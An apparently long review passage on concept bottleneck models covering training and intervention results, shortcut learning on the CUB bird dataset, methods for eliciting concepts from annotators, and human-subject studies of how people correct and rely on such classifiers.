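$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, end-to-end}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r},$$

where $r$ compares the two kinds of noise: it is the concepts' noise variance divided by the label's. Suppose there are 1,000 raw features and ten concepts. If the concepts have a tenth as much noise as the label, the bottleneck has at most 10% of the end-to-end model's excess error. If they are equally noisy, the limit rises to about 50%. Labelling concepts therefore pays best when there are few of them and they are more clear-cut than the label itself.

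Bottleneck models also made fewer errors when the background changed. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of scene, then shuffled which species appeared on which scene for the test. The end-to-end network misidentified 63% of the test birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training, and no single background reliably predicted it.

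### Correcting concepts from stored labels

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by taking corrections from the dataset's labels. On the knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the bird data, but it took several to make a large difference. The program corrected related bird concepts together, because a person who looks at a wing can give its colour once instead of answering a separate question about every colour.

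The training methods differed in how much they gained from corrections. On the knee data, the independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections, but better once all ten concepts were corrected. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which are what corrections supply. The other two were trained on predicted values, so corrections gave them an unfamiliar kind of input.

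Corrections can even increase a model's error. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the knees, so that the concept labels had little influence on training, replacing the predicted values with the true ones slightly increased the error. The model still had a value called "bone spur", but its label predictor had learned to use it as a measure of something else. Predicting concepts accurately doesn't guarantee that corrections will help much, either. Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a linear one left accuracy about the same before corrections but made the corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

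In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor receives a raw score for each concept, before the sigmoid function converts it to a probability. No raw score corresponds to a probability of exactly 1, so correcting a concept to "present" meant replacing its score with the 95th percentile of those seen in training. Feeding the label predictor probabilities instead made corrections more effective in the joint model, but raised its error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

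Experiments that use stored labels in place of a person's answers tend to overstate how much a person would help. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never misjudges a concept. The knee labels are more realistic, since most of them are one radiologist's reading. The knee result suggests that a radiologist and the model might do better together than either alone, but Koh and colleagues say that only careful human studies could establish this. The knee test is also somewhat circular, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so a correct bone spur value gives the classifier part of the basis for the answer.

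The knee labels have gaps as well. Radiologists had recorded most of the concepts only for people who showed arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Following earlier work, Koh and colleagues entered zero for everybody else, which made the two lowest grades nearly impossible to tell apart, so they merged those grades. They also dropped eight of the 18 concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the x-rays. The network had too few positive examples to learn these concepts, and including them made its grades less accurate. Labelled cases are therefore a poor way to teach a classifier a rare concept, even if every label is right.

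### How the bird labels were made

For each photograph in CUB, one Mechanical Turk worker recorded whether each of 312 attributes was present, for a total of about 3.7 million judgements. The worker also rated their certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). The workers were not bird experts, and many attributes are similar. Some workers called a belly red where others, looking at the same species, chose "rufous", a reddish brown.

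Koh and colleagues dealt with the inconsistency by taking a majority vote within each species. If workers saw black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, Koh and colleagues labeled every crow as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes that the vote had assigned to at least ten species, which reduced the 312 attributes to 112.

As a result, every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels. This reduces millions of judgements about photographs to a table of 200 species and 112 concepts, much like the table of animals and attributes that Lampert and colleagues took from psychological research. A crow whose wings are hidden in a photograph still has the label "black wings". If the males of a species are red and the females brown, one sex gets the wrong colour label. Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions but consider the approximation mostly true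 for this dataset.

Voting removes many individual mistakes, but it also means that a network that recognises a crow can give all 112 "correct" answers without examining any of the parts the concepts describe, such as the wings.

### What the bird classifiers learned

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, checked whether the models were taking this shortcut. They first compared the species labels with the workers' original judgements and found that they agreed on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Agreement rose to only 84% when they kept just the judgements that workers were most certain of, so workers' uncertainty was not the main cause of the disagreements. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen a concept that was marked absent in the species label.

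A concept predictor that reported what the workers saw would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. Koh and colleagues' models scored about 97%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can only score so far above 82% by predicting what is typical of the species, including concepts that the photograph doesn't show. The gap may overstate the problem a little, because some of the disagreements are the workers' mistakes, and a perfect observer might agree with the species labels more often.

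They then tested how well the concepts alone could identify a species. Classifiers that received only the workers' judgements of each photograph identified at most 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. As Saralajew and colleagues stress, 37.5% is not an upper limit, because the judgements are noisy and a yes/no answer discards gradations that a network can detect. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species. But these factors don't fully explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

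To find it, they limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They trained concept predictors that process only small square patches, and used each predictor's strongest response anywhere in the image as the concept's score. They then measured how many species a simple linear classifier could identify from those scores.

| What the concept predictor sees | Concepts correct | Species identified |
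|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patches 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patches 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores predicted species about as accurately as the workers' judgements did. Much of the extra accuracy therefore came from looking at more of the photograph than a single patch. Some of that information is legitimate, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing. The predictors also differ in other ways, and Saralajew and colleagues don't claim to know exactly how much each cause contributed. With the patches kept at 33 pixels, joint training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

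Small patches also showed where on the bird a concept score came from. With species labels, the strongest patch was near the correct part for 80% of the head concepts tested, but for only 21% of wing concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The predictor relied mostly on the head, which is very distinctive on these birds. Since every concept label follows from the species, the head is good evidence for the colour of the tail.

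Training on the workers' judgements of individual photographs weakened the shortcut. The share of body concepts located correctly rose from 18% to 46%, and of wing concepts from 21% to 39%, though the share of tail concepts only reached 8%. However, a joint concept bottleneck model identified 58% of species when trained on the workers' judgements, compared with 73% when trained on species labels.

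Saralajew and colleagues also blurred parts of photographs to test a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a single score. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. Someone checking the concept scores could not have told why the prediction had changed.

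This matters for interventions. If a model's "yellow wing" score actually reflects the head, the label predictor has learned to treat it as evidence about the head, and will still do so after a person looks at the wing and corrects the score. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test interventions, and their findings concern a single dataset. But that dataset is the standard one for this research, so a new method that scores a few points higher on it may simply be better at recognising species.

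### Listing raw features instead

Lage and Doshi-Velez wanted concept definitions that a person can read and check, which a neural network's concept predictor does not provide. In their method, the definitions are a table $A$ of zeros and ones with a row for each of $D$ raw features and a column for each of $C$ concepts. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if raw feature $i$ belongs to concept $j$. If $x_i$ counts how often raw feature $i$ appears in a record, then

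$$c_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{i=1}^{D} A_{ij}\,x_i \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Logistic regression then predicts the label from these values. Medical researchers often define conditions much as this formula does, by adding up the relevant codes and setting a threshold. Lage and Doshi-Velez simplify this by always setting the threshold at one. The rule is easy to check, but a single stray code can trigger it. A patient who once took lorazepam, an anxiety drug, to get through a medical scan would count as anxious.

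The user starts each concept with a single raw feature, called its seed. An algorithm then proposes other raw features to add. A good proposal has to improve the classifier's predictions and fit the user's idea of the concept, so the algorithm gives each raw feature two scores. The first is the accuracy the classifier would have if the user accepted the feature. The second estimates how likely the user is to accept it, based on earlier answers about raw features that tend to occur in the same records. The algorithm shortlists the 5% of raw features with the best accuracy scores, then proposes the one the user is most likely to accept.

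### Two proposals for "anxiety"

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's records use 1,000 different codes and a doctor seeds the concept "anxiety" with the code for generalized anxiety. The algorithm calculates how adding each remaining code would change accuracy, which is currently 58.0%. Lorazepam would raise it to 58.4% and "other insomnia" to 58.6%. Both codes make the shortlist of 50.

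The algorithm now compares the shortlisted codes with the seed. Of the patients with lorazepam or generalized anxiety in their records, 30% have both. For insomnia and generalized anxiety, the overlap is 12%. The algorithm therefore proposes lorazepam, even though insomnia would improve accuracy more. The doctor accepts, so the entry for lorazepam in the "anxiety" column changes from 0 to 1 and the algorithm refits the logistic regression.

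Suppose "other insomnia" comes next. The doctor rejects it because many people sleep badly without being anxious, so its entry stays at 0. Sleeping pills often appear in the same records as insomnia, so the algorithm now rates them as less likely to be accepted and moves them down the ranking.

| Codes in the patient's record | Seed only | Lorazepam accepted | If insomnia had been accepted too |
|---|---|---|---|
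| Generalized anxiety, lorazepam | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lorazepam | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other insomnia | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a doctor accepts lorazepam as a sign of anxiety, the classifier can identify an anxious patient whose own doctor never entered the diagnosis. The doctor might reject insomnia to keep the ordinary meaning of "anxiety", even though this makes the classifier somewhat less accurate. If insomnia helps to predict the outcome, the doctor can make it a separate concept.

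### What the lists cost in accuracy

Lage and Doshi-Velez tried the method on two tasks. The first was to tell well-rated restaurants from badly rated ones, using the words in their Yelp reviews and three concepts: mention of service, positive ambiance and positive food texture. The second was to predict which patients with depression would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. This task used four concepts: anxiety, addiction, hospital visits and being female. They had removed the patients' recorded gender, so the last concept had to rely on indirect signs among the codes.

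The program that stood in for the user received ten proposals for each concept and accepted those on the researchers' full list of raw features for that concept. A psychiatrist had advised on the lists for the hospital data. Concept accuracy in the table means agreement with the researchers' full list. Guessing would get the label right half the time.

| Method | Restaurants: label | Restaurants: concepts | Patients: label | Patients: concepts |
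|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing raw features | 78.0% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 77.8% |
| Labelling cases | 75.3% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 59.8% |
| Topic model | 81.1% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Logistic regression, few raw features | 69.6% | – | 58.8% | – |
| Small neural network | 90.9% | – | 63.5% | – |
| Random forest | 93.5% | – | 67.0% | – |

The method had the best concept accuracy on both tasks, beating case labelling by 10 and 18 percentage points when both received the same number of answers. The topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, predicted restaurant ratings better but matched the intended concepts less well. For example, one of its topics for food texture gave weight to the word "vegas".

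The lists scored more than 15 points lower on restaurants and more than 6 points lower on patients than a random forest, which is accurate but hard to interpret. The small neural network helps explain this gap. It also has a narrow bottleneck, with as many internal values as there are concepts, yet it scored almost 13 points higher than the lists on restaurants. It has some advantage because its values can be any number between 0 and 1, while the concepts are yes/no. But three values can also carry much more information about a restaurant when they don't have to be interpretable. The lists' win over the logistic regression is less impressive because that model could use only about as many raw features as there were concepts.

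The program only accepted raw features from the full list, so a learned concept could miss cases but never include a wrong one. The misses can be serious. In the restaurant run with the best concept accuracy, "mention of service" still contained only its seed word, "reservation", after ten proposals. Anyone who trusted the name would think the classifier also detected mentions of waiters and managers.

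A longer list does not necessarily improve prediction. When the researchers added words from the full restaurant lists at random, accuracy never matched the method's, apparently because some words fit the concept but hurt the predictions. On the hospital data, random additions needed about 50 codes per concept to match it. The algorithm saves the user a lot of work by looking for useful raw features, but as a result the finished definition covers the parts of the concept that help with one particular prediction.

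A real user would make mistakes that the program did not. Lage and Doshi-Velez point out that a user might accept a raw feature that seems to fit but makes the definition less faithful to what the user means. They leave open how accurately people can answer these questions.

### When several definitions predict equally well

A user who chooses seeds has to know which concepts to start from. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) remove that requirement in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their algorithm learns many complete sets of concepts from the raw data and the labels, discards those that predict poorly, and selects a few that differ as much as possible. An expert then chooses the set that makes the most sense. This works because very different concepts can fit the same data equally well, and when they do, accuracy can't be used to pick out the ones a person would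 recognise.

To test this, Brown and colleagues built an artificial dataset of six clusters of points that a classifier can label correctly using any of seven combinations of three concepts. With 20 proposals, their best selection methods found six of the seven combinations. Methods that grouped similar proposals and took one from the middle of each group found only one combination, perhaps because the middle can fall between two sensible concepts.

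They also used measurements from intensive care patients. They defined five concepts, such as a heart rate beyond a safe limit, and labelled a case urgent if at least two of them were present. The algorithm was not given the concept labels, but its 20 proposals for single concepts included four of the five, all except blood pressure. An expert who recognises one concept can also hold it fixed and ask for others that work well with it. This method found every valid completion on the artificial data, but on the patient data, holding the breathing-rate concept fixed produced only one or two of the other four.

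No expert took part in these experiments either. Brown and colleagues counted a concept as found if it closely matched one they had defined in advance, which doesn't show that a doctor would recognise it. With five vital signs, a doctor could probably recognise a proposed concept by seeing, for example, that it depends mostly on heart rate. This would be much harder with a thousand hospital codes.

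### How long each answer takes

The best-known timing evidence comes from *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006), a study of text classification. Six graduate students and two employees of an information technology company judged, one at a time, whether words and short phrases would help to tell two topics apart. They then sorted whole documents by topic. Judging a word took 2.8 seconds on average, and sorting a document took 14.3 seconds, about five times as long.

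The quick answers were also fairly good. Participants found 65% of the 20 most informative words for each topic, and 58% of the words they marked were among those 20. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents scored 38% and 35% on the same measures. One participant with no background in finance often confused news about company earnings with news about acquisitions, but she still recognised 14 of the 20 most informative words for the earnings topic and wrongly marked five others.

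Raghavan and colleagues then fed the stored answers to a classifier that had only seven labelled documents. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of relevant documents a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are relevant. The score rose from 0.04 to 0.60 for finding news about Hurricane Mitch, and from 0.49 to 0.60 for telling baseball from hockey. Knowing which words matter helps most when there are few labelled documents, because the classifier can't yet learn this from the documents alone.

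At these speeds, the 40 proposals in Lage and Doshi-Velez's hospital task would take about two minutes, and 40 case labels would take nearly ten. Their comparison gave both methods the same number of answers, so it probably understates the advantage of listing raw features per minute of a doctor's time, especially since reading a patient's chart is likely to take much longer than reading a news story. However, Raghavan and colleagues asked whether a word helps to predict the label, and nobody in either study measured how long it takes to answer the different question of whether a code belongs to the concept "anxiety".

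The advantage can disappear with images. In a user study of sports photographs, *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020) had people judge rules that give the same label to a whole group of similar images. People took 8.8 seconds to judge a rule and 4.1 to label one image. Images have no equivalent of a single word that people can judge at a glance, so to assess a rule they had to look over a group of about eight images on average, plus 15 related ones. A rule can still be worth the extra time because it labels many images at once.

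Labelling cases can also take little extra work if somebody has to examine them anyway. Koh and colleagues note that asking a doctor to add a few concepts while reading a scan may be little work compared with recruiting and scanning another patient. A system can combine the two kinds of answer. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes one that asks for labels on both words and documents and learns from the answers fast enough to use interactively.

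Mixing the questions may help because raw features can be hard to judge on their own. Raghavan and colleagues' participants labelled words faster than documents but rated them slightly harder to label, and those who knew little about a topic found words very hard. One participant marked "ct" as irrelevant to earnings reports and only realised that it stood for "cents" when she read the documents.

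## What must annotators know, and do they know it?

Every method of getting concepts from people takes some knowledge on their part for granted. Between them, the methods assume that annotators

- know which properties matter for the label
- can put those properties into words
- mean the same thing by a word as other annotators do
- can see whether a given case has the property
- can take in as many concepts as the classifier uses
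- can answer with a definite yes or no.

Most experiments simulate annotators with programs, which never have to see, remember or hesitate. Studies of real people give less favourable results, though some of the assumptions behind these simulations do much more damage than others when they are wrong.

### Which properties matter?

Flock's workers came up with useful concepts but ranked them by importance hardly better than chance. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) collected people's choices of which concepts to reason with for 900 bird photographs from CUB. People preferred different concepts and, like Flock's workers, struggled to pick out the most informative ones. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) report that a classifier did worse with the concepts people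 chose than with those the model identified.

People may have had good reasons for some of these choices. CUB's usual labels assign the same concepts to every bird of a species, so the concept that best predicts the species may describe a tail that isn't visible in the photograph.

If annotators misjudge a concept's importance, it does little harm as long as training on labelled cases sets the weights. It does more harm when annotators choose which concepts to list, because training can't give weight to a concept that nobody listed.

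### Can people put what they know into words?

Builders of expert systems faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system applies rules written by people, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis", and its builders got many of those rules by interviewing specialists. The interviews were slow, and specialists often couldn't state the rules they seemed to follow. The field called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, which is unrelated to the bottleneck in a concept bottleneck model.

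Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, offer an explanation. They reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour and also asked them about it. In one, people who were afraid of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up for a slide that announced an electric shock, but never for a picture of a snake. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who believed the sounds were meaningless, yet the two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were. In another, people changed their opinion after writing an essay against it, then reported that they had already held the new opinion a week earlier.

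Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own judgements often infer a plausible cause instead of recalling how they reached the judgement. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. This may be why Flock's workers underrated repetition, which doesn't sound like a plausible reason to enjoy a joke.

The argument applies only partly to naming concepts, because an annotator doesn't have to describe her own thinking correctly. Suppose an ornithologist recognises owls by their posture but believes she uses their round faces. "Round face" is still a good concept, and testing it on labelled photographs will confirm that it works. The drawback is that nobody suggests posture, the concept she actually uses.

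Other psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson too pessimistic. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats their dispute with Ericsson and Simon as typical of how polarised views on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon defended the reports people give while still working on a problem, when they are attending to the relevant information. People who explain themselves afterwards are more likely to forget or invent things. For collecting concepts, this favours asking the ornithologist what she is looking at while she sorts photographs, rather than asking her later how she tells owls from hawks.

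Builders of expert systems also changed their questions. Some had specialists correct the system one case at a time, a method called ripple-down rules. Others borrowed the repertory grid from clinical psychology. They showed specialists three familiar items, such as three diseases, and asked how two of them are alike and differ from the third. Zou and colleagues asked almost the same question with their triples, which produced more concepts than plain tagging. People also recognise a useful property more easily than they recall one, so it can help to show them candidates to judge, as Raghavan and colleagues did with words.

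These methods only help with knowledge that people can put into words. Kumar and colleagues' face classifier used resemblances, such as "a nose like this person's", that no interview technique would have turned into short descriptions.

### Do two people mean the same thing by a word?

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a small test of this outside image classification. Two annotators sorted 120 items into five categories, such as "data provision" and "factual correction", or marked them as "none". One annotator put 16 items under "synthesis and reframing" and the other put 36. Excluding items marked "none", their agreement had a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Why2Speak* attributes the low agreement to a fault in the categories, and argues that an automatic labeller can't be more reliable than the scheme it applies.

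Some of the disagreement probably comes from allowing only one category per item. On 13 items, one annotator chose "data provision" and the other chose "synthesis and reframing", and an item could reasonably be both. Separate yes/no questions, which most concept bottleneck models use, would have let the annotators agree on such items, but would still have left it unclear what "reframing" covers.

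Visual concepts have the same problem to a lesser degree, as when people gave different names to Parikh and Grauman's image divisions. A majority vote can settle each training case's label, but the person who later corrects the classifier didn't take part in the vote and may use the word differently. A written definition with a few borderline examples would help both the annotators and that person.

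### Can they see it?

People can often judge concepts more easily than labels. But *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that people miss many concepts, even ordinary ones.

In one study, 125 Mechanical Turk workers each looked at ten photographs of places. Three groups received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each concept as present or absent. Although the task needed no expertise, workers with only eight concepts to check found an average of 71.7% of those that the dataset recorded as present. Some of the misses may be errors in the dataset.

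These mistakes also changed the predicted label. For each of four kinds of place, a formula added up the weights of the concepts that the worker had marked, and the kind with the highest total was the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the dataset's concept values gave the same answer as the classifier they were explaining, so someone who reproduced those values would have scored 100%, but the workers' markings scored 64.8%. An experiment that simulates the annotator with stored values would have shown none of this loss.

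Concepts can also be harder than labels for machines to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect concepts and scored them by how well they ranked photographs with the concept above those without it, adjusting for how common each concept was. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for kinds of place. "Kitchen" scored 33.9%, while "stove" scored 18.2% and "refrigerator" 8.8%. A kitchen can fill the whole photograph, while the refrigerator may be only a white strip at the edge.

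### How many concepts can people take in?

The groups with longer lists took more time and made more mistakes. A fourth group saw example photographs for each possible answer instead of concepts, and chose the answer they thought the classifier would give.

| What workers saw | Concepts found | Median time per photograph | Classifier's answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
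| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Workers spent about 2.2 seconds per concept when given eight concepts and 1.4 seconds when given 32, so those with long lists seem to have hurried. The example photographs did almost as well as any of the lists and took the least time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, but that limit rests largely on workers' stated preferences. In a second task, workers saw bar charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the classifier, and chose the size they preferred. In total, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. No worker had to find 64 concepts in a photograph, and the recognition scores don't drop suddenly at 32. If the four groups were about the same size, each average score has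 a standard error of roughly five points, so the decline from 8 concepts to 32 is probably real, but the decline from 16 to 32 could be due to chance.

Still, the usual bird classifier has 112 concepts, far more than anyone in this study had to check. Knab and colleagues describe the conflict between making a concept set large enough to solve the task and keeping it small enough for a person to inspect. Barker and colleagues address this conflict with a model that can predict from a subset of its concepts, which users can choose.

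The limit mainly affects people who inspect or correct a prediction. Someone who labels training data can answer one question at a time, as Flock's workers did, so a long list costs more money but nobody has to keep all of it in mind.

### Can they give a definite yes or no?

In the earlier example of the osprey in shallow water, the predicted value for "webbed feet" was 0.8. The person checking that value may not be able to make out the feet through the ripples either. If she has to choose, entering "yes" lowers the probability of "bird of prey" to 0.13, and entering "no" raises it to 0.89. If she can enter 0.5, the probability is 0.52, which fairly reflects how little she can see.

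In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) let people express uncertainty about concepts. They recruited 89 crowd workers and showed each of them two bird photographs from CUB. For each of 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and tail shape, workers selected the values they thought possible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. This produced 4,984 answers. About half the photographs were ones the classifiers usually got wrong.

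A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Most workers were reasonably calibrated, but much of that came from correctly giving zero probability to rare values such as purple. Overall, they put small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Collins and colleagues suggest that workers saved effort by considering only a few values and rounding a likely one up to certainty. A few workers were very badly calibrated.

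Collins and colleagues judged each answer against the average of earlier annotations for the whole species, so a worker who correctly reports what an unusual bird looks like can be marked wrong.

They also tested how classifiers respond to uncertain corrections, first with artificial uncertainty, on a dataset of handwritten digits to add up and another of chest x-rays. Models trained only on definite concept labels gained much less from corrections that were even slightly uncertain. Some loss is unavoidable, since "probably webbed" contains less information than "webbed". But models trained on uncertain labels did better with uncertain corrections, so part of the loss came from the training. Too much uncertainty in training was also harmful.

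Collins and colleagues then studied the certainty ratings in CUB, where workers could mark an answer as "probably". A classifier needs a number, and nobody knows which number a worker meant. The choice of number sometimes changed the corrected model's accuracy dramatically. It also mattered which answers the uncertainty covered. Someone who calls a beak "probably dagger-shaped" may be certain that it isn't rounded and hesitate only between "dagger" and "pointed". Spreading the doubt over every possible shape, including "rounded", made the correction much less useful.

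The detailed answers from the 89 workers were harder still for the models to use. Some changed the predicted species from wrong to right, and others from right to wrong. Training on uncertain labels reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Letting annotators answer "I can't tell" is therefore not enough, because the classifier also has to learn how to use that answer.

### What happens when people work with the classifier

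Most tests of intervention still assume that the person correcting the model is always right. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), on cancer imaging, replaced every wrong concept prediction with the true value. This raised the diagnostic AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. Doing this in a clinic would require someone who already knew which predictions were wrong. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) deliberately made some simulated corrections wrong and found that even slight errors lowered accuracy considerably.

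Furby and colleagues put clinicians in this position. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, which showed either melanoma (a cancer) or seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). As a second opinion, they saw a concept bottleneck model's diagnosis and its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change any value with a slider. Half of them also saw heat maps of the image regions that influenced each concept's value.

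The clinicians got 78.3% of the diagnoses right, compared with 70% for the model alone on the same images. No group worked without the model, so we can't tell whether the model helped them. Seven of the twelve clinicians changed concept values, 93 times in all, and they were about as accurate as the other five (78.6% against 78.0%). Clinicians who saw heat maps scored 81.7% and those who didn't scored 75%, but with six people in each group the difference could easily be luck.

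The clinicians' changes generally kept the concept values as accurate or made them more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis, which suggests that clinicians were adjusting concepts the model gave little weight. They changed only two or three of the 22 concepts in a typical case, and about half of the changes looked like tests of how the model would react.

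Clinicians' reliance on the model is harder to interpret. In the 88 cases where they left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with its diagnosis 82% of the time. In the 32 cases where they changed something, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time, which is close to its actual accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that interventions help people trust a model about as much as its accuracy warrants. But the clinicians may have changed the concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

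*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison groups that the clinical study lacked, but its participants were lay people. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts required interpretation, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the other, 342 participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart using visible concepts such as "striped chest". Each participant judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. The model used only six concepts. The table gives the share of correct answers.

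| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of help improved accuracy on emails by about the same amount overall. On sparrows, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but they did not do significantly better than the group that saw just the label. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a prediction. Concepts did make a difference on emails the model got wrong, where people who could see but not change the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

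About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, accuracy in that group rose to 86%. This was higher than the label-only group's accuracy, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The exclusion makes the comparison less fair, since the people who remained may already have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference on emails, so motivation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

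Participants tended to change wrong concept values more often than correct ones. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the values that disagreed with the dataset and 5% of those that agreed. The gap was smaller on emails, at 22% and 9%, as one would expect if people don't share a definition of "operational tone". Even on sparrows, participants left two-thirds of the wrong values unchanged, although Bogani and colleagues had made the task unusually easy by choosing photographs in which every concept was visible and checking the concept values by hand.

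In both studies, participants who changed concepts rated the model lower than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a human novice. This was the only one of eight questions that showed the effect. Seeing the model miss a plainly striped chest could reasonably lower someone's opinion of it.

There is much less evidence on time. Furby and colleagues' clinicians rated the explanations about 3.5 out of 5 for being timely and efficient, but that rating doesn't measure how many minutes each case would take. If clinicians took as long per concept as the crowd workers who had 16 or 32 to check, checking 22 concepts would add more than half a minute to every image.

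### What crowd workers can supply, and what needs an expert

Crowd workers can supply properties that anyone can check by looking, if someone shows them suitable examples. They have more trouble with distinctions they lack the words for. For example, Collins and colleagues' workers rarely chose the colour "buff", even when it was correct. Crowd workers also cannot be expected to know which findings count as evidence of a disease.

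Medical concept lists therefore usually come from specialists. Two dermatologists chose the 48 concepts in the skin dataset that Furby and colleagues used. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), a single radiologist defined 11 concepts and also drew up a table of which ones go with each of six diagnostic labels, so the expert supplied part of the reasoning as well as the vocabulary. The paper justifies relying on one person on the grounds that the concepts are standard findings in x-ray reports and one radiologist normally writes each report. This supports the choice of concepts better than it supports the table, which another radiologist might have filled in differently.

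Experts' concepts aren't always usable. Furby and colleagues dropped 26 of the dermatologists' 48 concepts because each appeared in fewer than 50 images. Experts can also be uncertain. The chest x-ray dataset that Collins and colleagues used marks some findings as uncertain, although some of those marks may come from how the labels were extracted rather than from a radiologist's doubt.

Sometimes a specialist can name the concepts and leave the labelling to others. An ornithologist could define an owl's "facial disc" as a flat, round face with a rim of short feathers and add a few photographs, and crowd workers could then label thousands of birds. But even seeing a bone spur on an x-ray takes training, so a radiologist has to do both jobs.

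## What happens when concepts are missing or mislabelled?

A radiologist who names and labels the concepts herself can still leave one out. Suppose a classifier reads patients' records and predicts whether the doctor will prescribe penicillin. Doctors prescribe it for a bacterial throat infection unless the patient is allergic. The classifier's builders included "throat infection" as a concept but forgot the allergy.

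| Throat infection (named) | Penicillin allergy (not named) | Doctor prescribes penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

The last two rows have the same value for the named concept but different labels. A label predictor given only a yes or no for "throat infection" can't tell these two kinds of patient apart, just as the earlier bird classifier couldn't tell hawks from owls. If all four kinds of patient are equally common, the predictor can get at most 75% of cases right.

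### How the missing concept gets into the scores

A jointly trained model can do better than the table allows. The record mentions the allergy, so the concept predictor can detect it, and its output is a score between 0 and 1, not a plain yes or no. Suppose it learns to give infected patients a score of 0.78 if they have no allergy and 0.71 if they do, while everyone else scores close to 0. The label predictor can then put its cut-off between the two scores:

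$$P(\text{penicillin}) = \sigma(100\,\hat{c} - 74.5)$$

This gives 0.97 for a score of 0.78 and 0.03 for a score of 0.71, so the classifier now classifies all four rows correctly.

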